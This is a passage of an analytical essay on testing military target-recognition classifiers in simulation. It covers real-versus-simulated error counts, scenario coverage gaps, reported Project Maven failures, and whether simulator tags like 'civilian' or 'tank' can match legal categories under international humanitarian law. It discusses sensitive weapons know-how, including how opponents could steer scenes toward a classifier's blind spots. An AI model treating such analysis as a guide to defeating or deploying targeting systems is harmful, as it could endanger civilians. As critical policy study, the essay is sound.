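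The experimenters would draw scenes at random from a scenario program and stage them with real vehicles and the real sensor. They would measure the settings actually achieved, such as the angle of the turret and the temperature of the engine, and simulate those, as Fremont and colleagues did with the pedestrian. Otherwise, a parking mistake would count as a fault of the renderer. For every scene they would record whether the classifier labelled the simulated and the real image correctly, and count the pairs:

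| | Real image correct | Real image wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated image correct | a | b |
| Simulated image wrong | c | d |

The rate of false confidence is b / (a + b), the share of simulated passes that fail in reality, and the rate of false alarms is c / (c + d). The experimenters need all four counts because average accuracies can agree by accident. Suppose a classifier is right on 950 of 1,000 simulated images and on 950 of their 1,000 real counterparts, with a = 900, b = 50, c = 50 and d = 0. Every failure found in simulation is then a false alarm, and every real failure occurs in a scene that passed in simulation, so a simulated pass is no evidence that the classifier will pass on the real image.

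For the principle of distinction, the experimenters would have to count civilian vehicles and people separately, with b as the number of times the classifier correctly rejected a simulated bus as a target but then called the real one a tank. As with the acceptance thresholds, a limit of one per cent would require about 299 independent simulated passes, none of them followed by a failure in the real test. At the pace of the GoMentum tests, which took 10 to 15 minutes each, staging the real tests would take 50 to 75 hours. A weapons programme could manage that, at least for one set of conditions. Repeating the tests for every season and depression angle would take much more work, and the evidence, like a proof, might no longer hold after engineers retrain the classifier.

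A small first test could use SAMPLE, which contains 1,345 pairs of measured and simulated images. An experimenter would train a classifier on other measured images, run it on both images in each pair and publish the four counts. The SAMPLE experiments that Camus and colleagues discuss do not supply these counts, because they used the simulated images for training. An army that has made a fuller comparison with its own sensors may have reasons to keep the results secret. The SAMPLE result would be a best case, because the dataset's makers matched the vehicles so carefully. All ten classes are also military vehicles, so the test could not show how often the classifier mistakes civilian objects for military ones, which is the error that matters most for distinction.

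## Whether described scenes cover a battlefield

Even a perfect simulator would only show how a classifier performs in scenes that somebody has described. The treeline program, for example, allows only clear, overcast and rainy weather, so a classifier that was right in every scene it generates could still label every tank in snow as a bus.

### Values, combinations and variables

A clean result can miss a failure even within the conditions that its author had in mind. There are three kinds of gap:

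- *Unsampled values*: the program allows a value, but no run happened to use it. The classifier might fail only when the tank's heading lies between 211 and 213 degrees, and no sampled heading fell in that range.
- *Unsampled combinations*: the runs included rain and they included half-hidden tanks, but never a half-hidden tank in rain.
- *Missing variables*: the program has no setting for the thing that matters. If the library's only model of a tank has a bare roof, every tank in every scene has a bare roof.

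More computing closes the first two gaps. If a randomly chosen scene causes a failure with probability p, the chance that n independent runs all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a failure that occurs in one scene in 10,000, 4,000 runs miss it 67 per cent of the time, and 40,000 runs miss it less than 2 per cent of the time. If the failure depends on a variable missing from the program, p is zero and no number of runs will find it. The same is true of a value that the author left off a list, such as snow in the treeline program, until somebody adds it.

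Camus, Houssay and colleagues (2025) argue in *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* that nobody can measure enough real vehicles to cover all combinations of operating conditions, whereas a simulator can produce the variants at will. Their own set of simulated radar images covers ten vehicle types, three depression angles and a heading every half degree, which makes 21,600 images per simulator. It has only one computer model per type, however, so the T-72 appears at 720 headings with the same arrangement of equipment. The set was meant for training, and a network trained on images from two simulators reached almost 88 per cent accuracy on real ones. If it were used as a test set, it would hardly test whether a classifier can recognise a vehicle when its equipment changes, although it would test changes in heading thoroughly.

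### Counting the scenes

A modest grid for a target classifier might look like this:

| Variable | Values | Number of values |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle type | Military and civilian models | 10 |
| Heading | Every 10 degrees | 36 |
| Viewing angle | Five heights above the horizon | 5 |
| Hidden fraction | From none to half | 5 |
| Weather | Clear, overcast, rain, snow | 4 |
| Background | Field, treeline, village, road, sand, rubble | 6 |

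Multiplying the last column gives 216,000 scenes. At ten images per second, one computer renders them in six hours.

If an engineer adds a variable with eight values for what the crew has fixed to the vehicle or what has come off it, the total rises to 1,728,000 scenes, which take one computer two days. If she instead allows ten separate changes, each present or absent, every vehicle has 1,024 versions and the total is about 221 million scenes. Those would take one computer more than eight months, or a hundred computers less than three days.

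Scene descriptions also need variables for the camera's condition. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (2025) lists six things that can degrade a car's camera: misplacement, impact, contaminants, obstructions, lens scratches and movement. Its grid of their combinations has 108 rows. Combining each row with each of the original 216,000 scenes gives more than 23 million scenes.

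An army could render grids of this size for a while, though each added variable multiplies the rendering time. But somebody has to think of a variable before its rendering time matters.

### Every pair at least once

Software testers have long had a way to avoid running the whole grid. *Combinatorial coverage* requires every combination of a few values to appear at least once, instead of every complete scene. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, define it as:

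CCᵗ(D) = |Dᵗ| / |Uᵗ|

Here t is the number of values in each combination, Uᵗ is the set of all valid combinations of that size, and Dᵗ is the set of those that appear in the test data D. With t = 2, a test set has full coverage when it contains every valid pair, such as snow with each background and each background with each vehicle.

The grid above contains 1,429 such pairs. Each scene includes 15 of them, and 360 well-chosen scenes can cover them all. This is the minimum, because the 36 headings and ten vehicles alone form 360 pairs. Adding the variable with eight kinds of alteration makes the full grid eight times larger, but 360 scenes can still cover every pair. Covering every triple in the original grid takes at least 2,160 scenes.

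*Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) justifies testing combinations of values by citing studies of ordinary software, which show that tests of two- to four-way combinations can find more than 90 per cent of failures. It also warns that a fault may need more values to coincide than the tests combine, so testers usually add random scenes.

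In the example, vehicle, weather, background and hidden fraction form 1,200 four-way combinations. A set of 360 scenes misses at least 70 per cent of them. If the classifier fails only on one type of truck, in snow, in a village, half hidden, a test set that covers every pair of values will probably not include that combination.

There is also less reason to expect the 90 per cent figure to hold for neural networks. A conventional program often fails because one branch of its code is wrong, and a few inputs decide whether that branch runs. A network combines all its inputs at once. Cody and colleagues note that a network's faults may not recur reliably, so testing a combination once may not be enough.

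Their experiment shows how much depends on the list of variables. They trained a network on 9,000 upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. It recognised 99 per cent of upright digits, 44 per cent of those rotated by 45 degrees and 17 per cent of those rotated by 90 degrees. They described each image by four variables: which digit it was, whether the digit contained a closed loop, how much ink it had, and its region on a map that another network made by compressing the images. For each angle, they calculated what share of the pairs of values found in the upright images was absent from the rotated ones. This share rose from zero to 28 per cent as accuracy fell.

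Without the map region as a variable, the relation between coverage and error disappeared. The other three variables hardly change when a digit is rotated, so a tester who used only those would have seen good coverage while the network was getting most answers wrong. Yet no person would have included the map region in a scene description.

Even with all four variables, an image could be covered and still be misclassified. At 90 degrees, 6,848 of the 10,000 images contained only pairs that also occurred in the upright data, and the network recognised 21 per cent of these, compared with 9 per cent of the rest. Coverage therefore helped to predict where the network would do worst, but did not justify trusting it elsewhere.

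Full coverage also depends on how the author divided each variable, a point *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (2024) makes about all such test sets. If the author divides the weather into "dry" and "wet", a set can contain every pair and still include no snow. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) recommends grouping variables where possible to reduce their number, but warns that a group may hide a distinction that matters for safety.

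A covering set also doesn't provide an accuracy figure, because rare and common combinations appear in it about equally often. The 2024 work tried this method on a small set of categories, such as persons, vehicles and accessories, and concluded that it will never reproduce the quality figures that a developer reports. To get such a figure, a tester has to know how often each scene occurs.

### Roads and battlefields

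Developers of driverless cars can check roughly whether the scenes they describe cover the conditions a car will meet. They first define an *operational design domain*, which states where and when the system has to work, such as on motorways, by day, without snow. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) acknowledges that nobody can list every driving situation within such limits. Even so, Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, expects a similar statement for learned systems in aircraft, with tests that cover the whole domain.

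Several things make this manageable on a road. A map fixes where the lanes and crossings are. Traffic rules keep most vehicles on one side and pointing the same way, which is why Scenic can place a car sensibly by default. Fleets of cars with cameras record how often it rains, how often a cyclist appears and how far ahead she usually is. If p(s) is the frequency of scene s, and e(s) is 1 when the system fails in that scene and 0 otherwise, the failure rate to expect is:

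failure rate = sum over all s of p(s) · e(s).

On the road, p hardly depends on e, because other drivers do not try to create the scenes a car's camera handles worst. Traffic does change, as when electric scooters appeared, but slowly and mostly not in response to any particular car's software.

In war, the opponent influences p and has good reason to raise it where e is 1. Suppose a classifier is wrong in 2,160 of the 216,000 scenes in the grid, so that it scores 99 per cent when all scenes are equally likely. If 30 per cent of the opponent's vehicles later appear in those 2,160 scenes, accuracy falls to 70 per cent. The classifier has not changed and the test contained no mistake, but the distribution in the scenario program no longer matches the one in the field. Recording more footage helps only temporarily, because the recordings show what the opponent did before it learned what the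 classifier recognises.

An opponent has a limited choice of scenes, because it may not know where the classifier fails and its vehicles still have to move, see and shoot. Some battles also resemble the description better than others. Air Force Times quotes Ihor Matviyuk, the director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, who considers automatic targeting effective in massive offensives where the targets are not camouflaged. He estimated that on the front in March 2026 it captured fewer than half of the targets, because "they are all still camouflaged". This is one manufacturer's estimate, unsupported by a count, but he had a commercial reason to give a higher one.

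Vehicles also change for reasons unrelated to recognition software. Since 2022, photographs from Ukraine have shown tanks with welded cages and screens over their turrets. In 2024, Russian tanks began to appear under sheet-metal shells that covered most of the vehicle, and the press called them "turtle tanks". Crews built these structures mainly to protect against small explosive drones. An engineer who wrote a scenario program in 2021 could have thoroughly varied the tank's type, paint, heading and surroundings, but would hardly have thought to include a sheet-metal shell. Unlike a decoy, a tank under such a shell is a tank by everyone's definition, and it only looks different from the tanks in the library.

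### What happened when the conditions changed

There are few publicly available figures on how military classifiers perform outside their training conditions. Those that exist come from officials' remarks and press reports, usually without the number of images or a definition of "accuracy".

Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports on an experimental target recogniser that Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described in December 2021. The program first worked with slanting views of one surface-to-surface missile, then with views of several missiles from a different sensor almost directly overhead. It was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but gave its confidence as 90 per cent. Simpson worried more about the confidence than about the accuracy. A rule that a weapon must hold fire when its classifier's confidence is low would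 have given little protection here, because the confidence was high.

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone footage. York (2024), in *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields*, cites figures from Bloomberg: soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 per cent of the time, and 30 per cent in snow.

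Katrina Manson, the Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about the project, has since given more detail in an interview with The Wire China. The developers trained the early algorithms on footage from the Middle East. In the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was mostly green, accuracy fell to 30 per cent or lower. In Ukraine, the algorithms failed to recognise tanks or objects in snow, and they could not identify which tanks had lost their turrets, which made them useless for assessing damage. Detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 per cent. The scores recovered after the Americans collected new satellite images, including pictures of the Russian column on the road to Kyiv, and had the companies retrain the algorithms.

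In 2023 the US military began a large effort to collect images of Chinese ships, and its algorithms can now sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer. But Manson told The Wire China that if a drone boat has only one camera, a drop of spray on the lens can disturb the tracking. She says in a podcast interview, *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), that automatic target recognition has not been successful on the autonomous drones she investigated.

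Most of these failures involved ordinary variables such as snow, vegetation, viewing angle and battle damage, which radar testers had already listed as operating conditions in the 1990s. The developers had trained their classifiers on recorded images that happened to come from one place or one angle, so the failures are weak evidence against scenario programs themselves. But they show that competent organisations with large budgets leave out conditions that any tank commander could have named.

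### Military scenario files

Armed forces already write formal descriptions of battles, so using those as scenario programs would be natural. The Simulation Interoperability Standards Organization published the Military Scenario Definition Language in 2008 as a standard that lets different combat simulators load the same starting situation. A file specifies the area and the weather, the sides and their alliances, the units with their equipment and positions, and the lines and zones that a commander draws on a map. A companion language covers orders, and a newer standard, C2SIM, combines the two.

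Such a file could help with part of the problem. It reflects how armies deploy, so it would place supply trucks behind a tank company instead of scattering vehicles at random. It could also put civilian traffic on the roads a unit has to cross.

But the standard treats a tank as a map symbol with a name, a location and a direction of movement. That is enough for a simulator that calculates which unit reaches a bridge first. The standard was not designed to describe the mud on the hull, the branches tied to it, a missing side skirt or the warmth of the engine. When a renderer loads the file, it draws whatever model its own library holds for that symbol, so every tank of that type looks the same. A test could use a thousand realistic deployments from staff exercises and still show only one appearance of the T-72. Somebody would have to add the variables that matter to a classifier in a separate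 description, such as a Scenic program.

### Extending the description after a failure

Defenders of scenario programs can accept all of this and still prefer them to collections of photographs. A folder of 100,000 photographs also omits conditions, and someone has to look through it to find out which ones. A reader of the treeline program can notice the missing snow within a minute, add one word and run the tests again. The TaxiNet researchers extended their scenes in much the same way after the failures at the runway crossing.

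Duvvuru, Zhang and colleagues (2025) partly automated the extension for civilian drones in *LLM-Agents Driven Automated Simulation Testing and Analysis of small Uncrewed Aerial Systems*. They collected 205 incidents from British accident reports, a NASA reporting system and a Wikipedia list. A language model uses these records to draft new test scenes, each with an environment, a mission and the properties to check. A person reviews the draft before other models turn it into settings for a simulator.

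One of their examples shows why records help. A drone was following a person on an electric scooter when a dog crossed the path. The drone switched to following the dog and crashed into a tree. Few developers would have thought of that scene beforehand, but once it has happened, anyone can write it down and vary the dog's speed, size and distance.

This is a strong argument for writing the scenes down, and the Maven episode supports it, since performance recovered when the developers added the missing conditions. Its weakness is that the new variable enters the program after a failure in the field. Such a failure is far more serious for a weapon, which may kill a bus full of people, than for a hobby drone, which breaks a propeller.

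Speed also matters, because an enemy crew can weld a cage to a tank in an afternoon, and the developers then have to notice the change, collect or simulate new images, retrain the network and repeat the tests. Manson says in one interview that the retraining for Ukraine happened overnight and in the other that the recovery took time, which she considers critical in the opening days of a war.

The people who maintain the scenario program also have to learn that a failure occurred. If a drone crashes in the woods, its owner can find it. But a tank that the classifier missed usually leaves no record, and a farmer whom it mistook for a fighter may be counted as a fighter unless somebody investigates. Air Force Times, citing Politico, reports that in early 2026 the US defence secretary cut the team that assesses civilian casualties at Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East,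 from ten people to one. With so few investigators, the program's maintainers are least likely to hear about the mistakes most relevant to distinction.

A commander can enforce some limits before anything goes wrong. Thermometers, clocks and weather reports don't depend on the classifier, so the commander can use them to forbid its use in snow or at night until somebody has tested it in those conditions. Driverless cars stay within their design domain in much the same way. This method works for listed variables that another instrument can measure. No instrument detects that the vehicle ahead has acquired a shape missing from the library, and the Air Force test showed that the classifier's own confidence may give no warning either.

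## Whether a simulator's label can stand for a legal category

A simulator supplies the correct label for every image because someone entered it. An officer can check the label "tank" by comparing the simulated vehicle with a real one. But whether someone is a "civilian" depends on membership and conduct, which somebody has to invent for a simulated figure.

### How a tag becomes the right answer

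A label typically reaches the test like this:

1. An artist builds a three-dimensional model, for example a man in jeans and a checked shirt who walks with empty hands.
2. Somebody files the model in a library under a class name, such as "civilian". In CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, the tag depends on the folder that holds the file, so any figure in the pedestrian folder counts as a pedestrian.
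3. A scene author asks for a civilian near the treeline, and the simulator picks a model from that class and renders it.
4. The classifier receives the pixels and returns a label, and the test program checks whether the label matches the class name.

A simulator's labels can be assigned without any legal judgement. That does little harm in tests of driverless cars, because a pedestrian is a person on foot. But an artist modelling "a civilian" can only use visible features, such as clothing, posture and held objects, so the label records only those choices. A classifier's score of 99 per cent means that its output matches those labels in 99 per cent of the images, which does not show that it can recognise who is legally a civilian.

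An inspector with a photograph can at least visit the place and find out who the person was. A simulated person has no identity beyond their file, so nobody can check their label against anything else.

Suppose two states are at war. A simulated test gives a weapon credit for engaging anything tagged "fighter" or "tank" and records a violation when it engages anything tagged "civilian". The score would be wrong in each of these scenes:

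| In the scene | Likely tag | Score if the weapon engages | Position in law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-duty soldier in jeans, unarmed | Civilian | Violation | Combatant, open to attack |
| Villager with a rifle guarding his sheep | Fighter | Credit | Civilian, protected |
| Army medic in camouflage | Fighter | Credit | Specially protected, unless she commits acts harmful to the enemy |
| Soldier unconscious from a wound | Fighter | Credit | Out of the fight, protected |
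| Man in overalls laying a mine for the enemy | Civilian | Violation | Open to attack while he does so |
| Bus carrying troops to the front | Civilian | Violation | Military objective because of its use |
| Old tank on a plinth as a war memorial | Tank | Credit | Civilian object, unless somebody puts it to military use |

The weapon gains credit for four unlawful attacks and loses credit for three lawful ones. Developers who tuned a classifier to this score would train it to spare disguised soldiers and attack wounded ones.

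A simulator's developer could tag each figure by legal status instead of appearance. In a simulation of 1,000 people, 100 might be fighters and 900 civilians, with 40 of the fighters wearing ordinary clothes and carrying no rifles, and 30 of the civilians carrying rifles. A classifier that detected uniforms and rifles perfectly would be 100 per cent accurate if the tags followed appearance, but 93 per cent accurate if they followed legal status. In the second case, a third of the people it labelled "fighter" would be civilians (30 out of 90).

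The lower score is much more informative, but it depends on the made-up figures 40 and 30. A classifier can pass a test that uses tags based on appearance, but that test measures the wrong thing. Basing the tags on status makes them correct, but no classifier can reliably infer them from the picture.

A class can also be easy to check but have no legal meaning. Among the risks of automated targeting, Conn and colleagues list a weapon that targets everyone with a defined characteristic, such as wearing glasses. A simulator could label glasses without error, and a verifier might prove that a classifier recognises them in every rendered image. That proof would be no evidence that people who wear glasses are lawful targets.

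### When a tank is not a lawful target

Tanks look like a much better case, since a vehicle's type is a physical fact. But the law does not contain a list of vehicle types. Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I sets two conditions for an object to be a military objective:

- It makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use.
- Destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

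Of the four grounds in the first condition, only nature has much to do with appearance. A bridge may qualify because of its location, and a hotel because an army intends to house troops there. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, cites the British military manual's example of a headquarters that stops being a military objective once the formation moves elsewhere. The building looks the same after the move, so a simulator would render it with the same pixels as before.

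A working tank contributes to military action by its nature, and many military lawyers would say that destroying an enemy's tank almost always offers an advantage. The second condition still excludes some tanks, because destroying the memorial on its plinth or a burnt-out wreck offers no advantage. A tank that the attacker's own infantry captured an hour ago is still a T-72, but destroying it would only help the enemy. Sari quotes a study of military objectives which concludes that the phrase about circumstances prevents commanders from relying only on abstract categories.

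An attack can be unlawful even when the tank is a military objective. Proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. It may therefore be unlawful to attack a single tank parked against the wall of a full hospital, at least with a large bomb. If the crew have climbed out and are standing beside the tank with their hands up, the tank has not changed, but an attack that would kill them raises a separate legal problem.

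"Tank" is the correct label in all these scenes, so a test that only compares tags would record a success. A scene author can include the hospital and add a rule about it because it is visible, but the tank's capture an hour earlier may have left no mark on the vehicle.

### What the duty to verify involves

Article 57 of the protocol regulates how an attacker finds out whether a target is lawful. Those who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to verify that its objectives are military objectives and not civilians, civilian objects or anything under special protection. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, examines how this duty applies when the weapon itself picks the target. He divides it into four tasks:

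- *Information gathering*: collecting evidence about the possible target and its surroundings.
- *Reliability assessment*: judging how far that evidence can be trusted.
- *Legal characterisation*: deciding whether something of this kind is a military objective.
- *Individuation*: confirming that the particular person or object about to be attacked is the one to which the evidence and the legal judgement apply.

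The duty concerns the particular object, not its class. A commander can decide before launch that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives, but, as Sari points out, that does not establish whether the object in front of the sensor is a rocket launcher or a lorry. Simulated tests can show how often a classifier confuses the two and under what conditions. The results are evidence about reliability and individuation, but the legal characterisation has to come from outside the simulator.

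The duty is also one of conduct rather than result. When states negotiated the protocol in the 1970s, they rejected as unrealistic a draft that would have required attackers to "ensure" that they had correctly identified their targets. An attacker who took every feasible precaution and still hit a bus has not necessarily broken Article 57. An army could therefore comply without a theorem that covers every image. Even with one, it could break the rule by relying on last week's intelligence, because the duty to verify continues until the attack. Danish and Norwegian military manuals state explicitly that a place on an approved target list does not discharge this duty.

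Sari compares two weapons to show how much of the work a machine might take over. One is Harpy, an Israeli weapon that attacks radars. People have already decided that hostile air-defence radars are military objectives, and Harpy recognises them by their emissions, which also define the category. This leaves little room for error between matching a signal and assigning the legal category, except in cases such as a radar on a school roof.

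Sari's other example is based on the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb with learned target recognition. In ordinary use, the operator assigns a target to each bomb. Sari imagines a version that searches an area for air-defence vehicles and self-propelled guns, ranks what it finds and chooses a target. It would rely on learned features as substitutes for the legally relevant ones, so its reliability would depend on how closely those features match the legal category.

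A simulated test measures how well the classifier's label matches the simulator's tag. It cannot measure how well the tag matches the legal category, however many scenes are run. The two rarely differ for an air-defence vehicle, and an expert can list the exceptions, but a "fighter" tag stops matching the law whenever the person changes clothes, drops a weapon or is wounded.

Sari is also concerned about weapons that keep learning. If such a weapon adjusted its own target profiles or thresholds, it would be hard to tell whether it was applying the commander's legal judgement or replacing it.

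### How much doubt is too much

Article 50 requires that a person be presumed a civilian in case of doubt, and Article 52(3) sets a similar rule for objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. If it is doubtful whether such an object is contributing to military action, the attacker must presume that it is not.

Sari finds states differ over how much doubt triggers these presumptions. Norway permits an attack if it is more likely than not that the target is lawful. France and Spain require reasonable certainty. Britain applies the presumption only where there is "substantial doubt", and the United States requires an honest, good-faith belief based on more than speculation. Under the ICRC's commentary, attackers should seek more information even when the doubt is slight, a standard many lawyers reject as unworkable. Sari thinks no fixed threshold is right, because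 the necessary certainty depends on the military advantage and the danger of a mistake.

Sari also argues that a machine can apply the presumption. A machine that holds fire whenever its confidence falls below a set level treats the doubtful object as civilian, as the rule requires. Damian Copeland, whose work on weapons reviews Sari discusses, points out that words such as "doubt" and "recognise" seem to presuppose a human mind, so a state could reserve these judgements for people. Sari replies that the rule prescribes what must happen in case of doubt, not who must have the doubt. His reading is plausible, but it depends heavily on the confidence figure.

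That figure can be badly misleading even if the classifier performs exactly as it did in the simulator. Suppose it recognises 95 per cent of tanks and labels 1 per cent of civilian vehicles "tank". If the scenario program generates equal numbers of both, 99 per cent of the "tank" labels are right. In a district with 100 tanks and 20,000 civilian vehicles, the classifier will correctly label 95 tanks and wrongly label 200 civilian vehicles, so only 32 per cent of its "tank" labels will be right. A commander who knew nothing else about the vehicles could not attack on that basis even under Norway's rule.

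Only the traffic has changed in this example, so a threshold chosen in simulation needs a commander's estimate of what is actually on the roads.

Confidence in a label also does not resolve doubt about legal status. A classifier may correctly label a picture as showing a man with a rifle, with 99.9 per cent confidence, when nobody knows whether he is a shepherd. Sari reports that the US military's law of war manual does not accept being a male of military age as a sufficient basis for attack, although age and sex are attributes a classifier might recognise well.

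### The case for objects that are military by nature

Supporters of simulated testing can accept most of this and still argue that it matters for weapons aimed at tanks, missiles or warships. They would split the claim that a weapon attacks lawfully in two:

- *Recognition claim*: if the weapon engages an object, the object is an enemy tank in working order.
- *Context claim*: every working enemy tank in this area during this period is a lawful target, with no civilians close enough to make the attack disproportionate.

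If both claims are true, every engagement in that area and period respects distinction and proportionality. Engineers can support much of the recognition claim with simulated searches, proofs and tests on real sensors. The commander is responsible for the context claim and can support it with reconnaissance, intelligence and limits on time and place. Neither has to define "civilian" in pixels, because the commander keeps the weapon away from places where it would need that definition.

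This arrangement resembles much current practice. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) describes existing autonomous weapons as used against missiles, radars and warships, generally where civilians are absent and often under human supervision. No civilian object resembles a missile flying towards a ship at twice the speed of sound, so a simulator's tag for such a missile practically matches the legal category. Tanks are harder because one may be wrecked, captured or in a village, but these exceptions are few enough for a commander to check many of them.

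The ICRC accepts a version of this approach. In the summary of its August 2026 working paper, it recommends limiting autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature and prohibiting those that target people directly. The disagreement over tanks is therefore mainly about who makes the legal assessment and when.

According to Sari, the ICRC holds that people cannot delegate the legal assessment to a machine, so they have to complete it before they activate the weapon. The user must consider every strike that might follow anywhere in the area while the weapon is active. This assessment has the same logical form as the context claim, and the ICRC's proposed limits on target types, area and duration are ways of making it true.

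Sari objects that nobody can finish verifying a target that the weapon has not yet found. At activation, people can assess only a class of targets, while Article 57 concerns the particular object. If people had to complete every legal assessment beforehand, he argues, no weapon that selects its own targets could ever be lawful. Some scholars accept that conclusion, but the ICRC does not. Sari finds nothing in the article that reserves these assessments for humans, so he judges a machine by whether it can perform them well enough.

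He seems right that a judgement about a class is not enough to verify an individual object. A commander who correctly says "all tanks there are lawful targets" still relies on the machine to recognise a tank. His argument also makes good testing more important, because the classifier would be carrying out part of a legal duty. He adds that where people can feasibly verify a target with more confidence than a machine, they must do so, other things being equal. On Bloomberg's figures for Project Maven, the law would therefore favour using soldiers over the software, unless the delay would do too much harm.

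Proportionality is harder to divide between commander and machine, because nobody can weigh the harm before knowing which tank the weapon will attack and what is near it. Sari considers three solutions. The weapon can return the decision to a person, which takes time. It can make the assessment itself, which hardly anyone thinks current systems can do. Or it can break off the attack whenever it detects a risk to civilians.

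The duty to break off an attack could be written as a rule that a simulator can test quite well, such as "never engage if there is a person within 200 metres of the target". Like the braking rule for cars, this applies to everyone, so the classifier does not have to decide who is a civilian. The classifier still has to detect people, including those inside buildings. Sari notes that breaking off so readily would severely limit the weapon's usefulness. He also thinks it would be difficult to avoid every risk to civilian objects, which are nearly everywhere.

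### Why people are different

When the targets are people, the recognition claim can be true while the context claim is false. A simulator might support the recognition claim that the weapon only engages people who look like fighters. The context claim would then be that everyone in the area who looks like a fighter is a lawful target. This is false in a town, where armed shepherds, medics and a boy in his brother's army jacket can look like fighters without being lawful targets.

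The context claim can become false even in an area that all civilians have left, because the weapon's first shot can wound a soldier too badly for him to defend himself, which puts him out of the fight. In its working paper, the ICRC (2026) warns of this danger to wounded, sick and surrendering combatants, including possible violations of the ban on giving "no quarter" (leaving no survivors). A better classifier of uniforms would not help, because wounded soldiers still wear them.

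Courts have also required individual assessment. Sari describes a case before the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia in which the defence tried to justify attacks by the character of the zones they took place in. The appeals judges rejected this argument and required civilians and combatants to be distinguished case by case. Israel's Supreme Court required thoroughly verified information about a particular civilian's identity and activity before he could be attacked for taking part in hostilities. A simulator label applied to everyone with the same silhouette falls far short of these requirements.

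In Sari's summary, the ICRC's general argument is that a person's status depends on context and on value judgements that a generalised target profile cannot capture. Sari cites a reply from Diego Mauri that this objection is ultimately technological and that progress in machine learning may overtake it. The reply has some merit, since a weapon with video could learn to recognise raised hands or a body that has stopped moving. Developers could test a rule against engaging anyone who shows either sign, and the rule would save some lives.

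But better recognition would not reveal whether someone belongs to an armed group or the purpose of a journey. The ICRC has the stronger case on human targets, at least against weapons that select people by appearance. Sari's approach would permit such a weapon only if it could verify its targets with no more doubt than the law allows, and a simulator score based on costume cannot show that it can.

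States have not settled which targets autonomous weapons may attack. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended on 21 November 2026 with a two-year mandate to develop an instrument that may or may not become binding. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. It again called for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that directly target humans, and for restrictions on the rest. The draft text of June 2026 would require an "appropriate" level of human judgement and control, but Sari finds that it does not specify which parts of target verification a machine may perform.

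The American rules are also unsettled. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the defence secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. That period ended on 3 September, but a published replacement is hard to find.

### What a weapons reviewer can use

A reviewer who accepts that the simulator's tags are not legal findings can still learn a lot from simulated verification, especially from the failures. If a search finds that the classifier labels a school bus as an armoured carrier when the sun is low, the reviewer can see the problem without settling a fine point of law. The reviewer can then ask the developers to repeat the scene with a real bus and the real sensor, and can forbid use in low sun until they have. A thousand passes are weaker evidence, because each depends on the simulator, the choice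 of scenes and the tags all being right.

The assumptions are useful too, if somebody writes them down. For every class in the library, a reviewer could ask who chose the tag, which visible features the models share, and which people or objects with a different legal status look the same. For "fighter", the shared features might be camouflage and a rifle, which medics, hunters and prisoners' guards also wear or carry. The database that Conn and colleagues propose for each weapon would be a sensible place to record these answers. Some would limit how the weapon can be used. For example, if the testers assumed that no wrecks would be present, the commander should not send the weapon over a recent battlefield.

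The list of simulated scenes shows which circumstances of use the developers considered, and a reviewer can compare it with an independent list. *Field manual multi-domain scenario catalogue* (2026), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, describes air, land and naval situations and attaches questions about humanitarian law to each. If the simulated scenes include no wounded soldiers, the reviewer can see that the tests provide no evidence about them.

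These records cannot replace the legal characterisation of a target, the assessment of proportionality or the commander's duty to verify, all of which depend on the situation at the time. But they could prevent an army from applying old test results to situations they don't cover. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that an American memorandum of 28 September 2026 calls for reviewers to finish legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within ten days of receiving the required information. Approvers must also use existing test results from other services and agencies when commanders face the same threat. A precise list of scenes would help a reviewer decide within those ten days whether the threat is the same. A classifier tested on military drones over an empty range may recognise small quadcopters very well, but over a city the same model of quadcopter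 may belong to a television crew.
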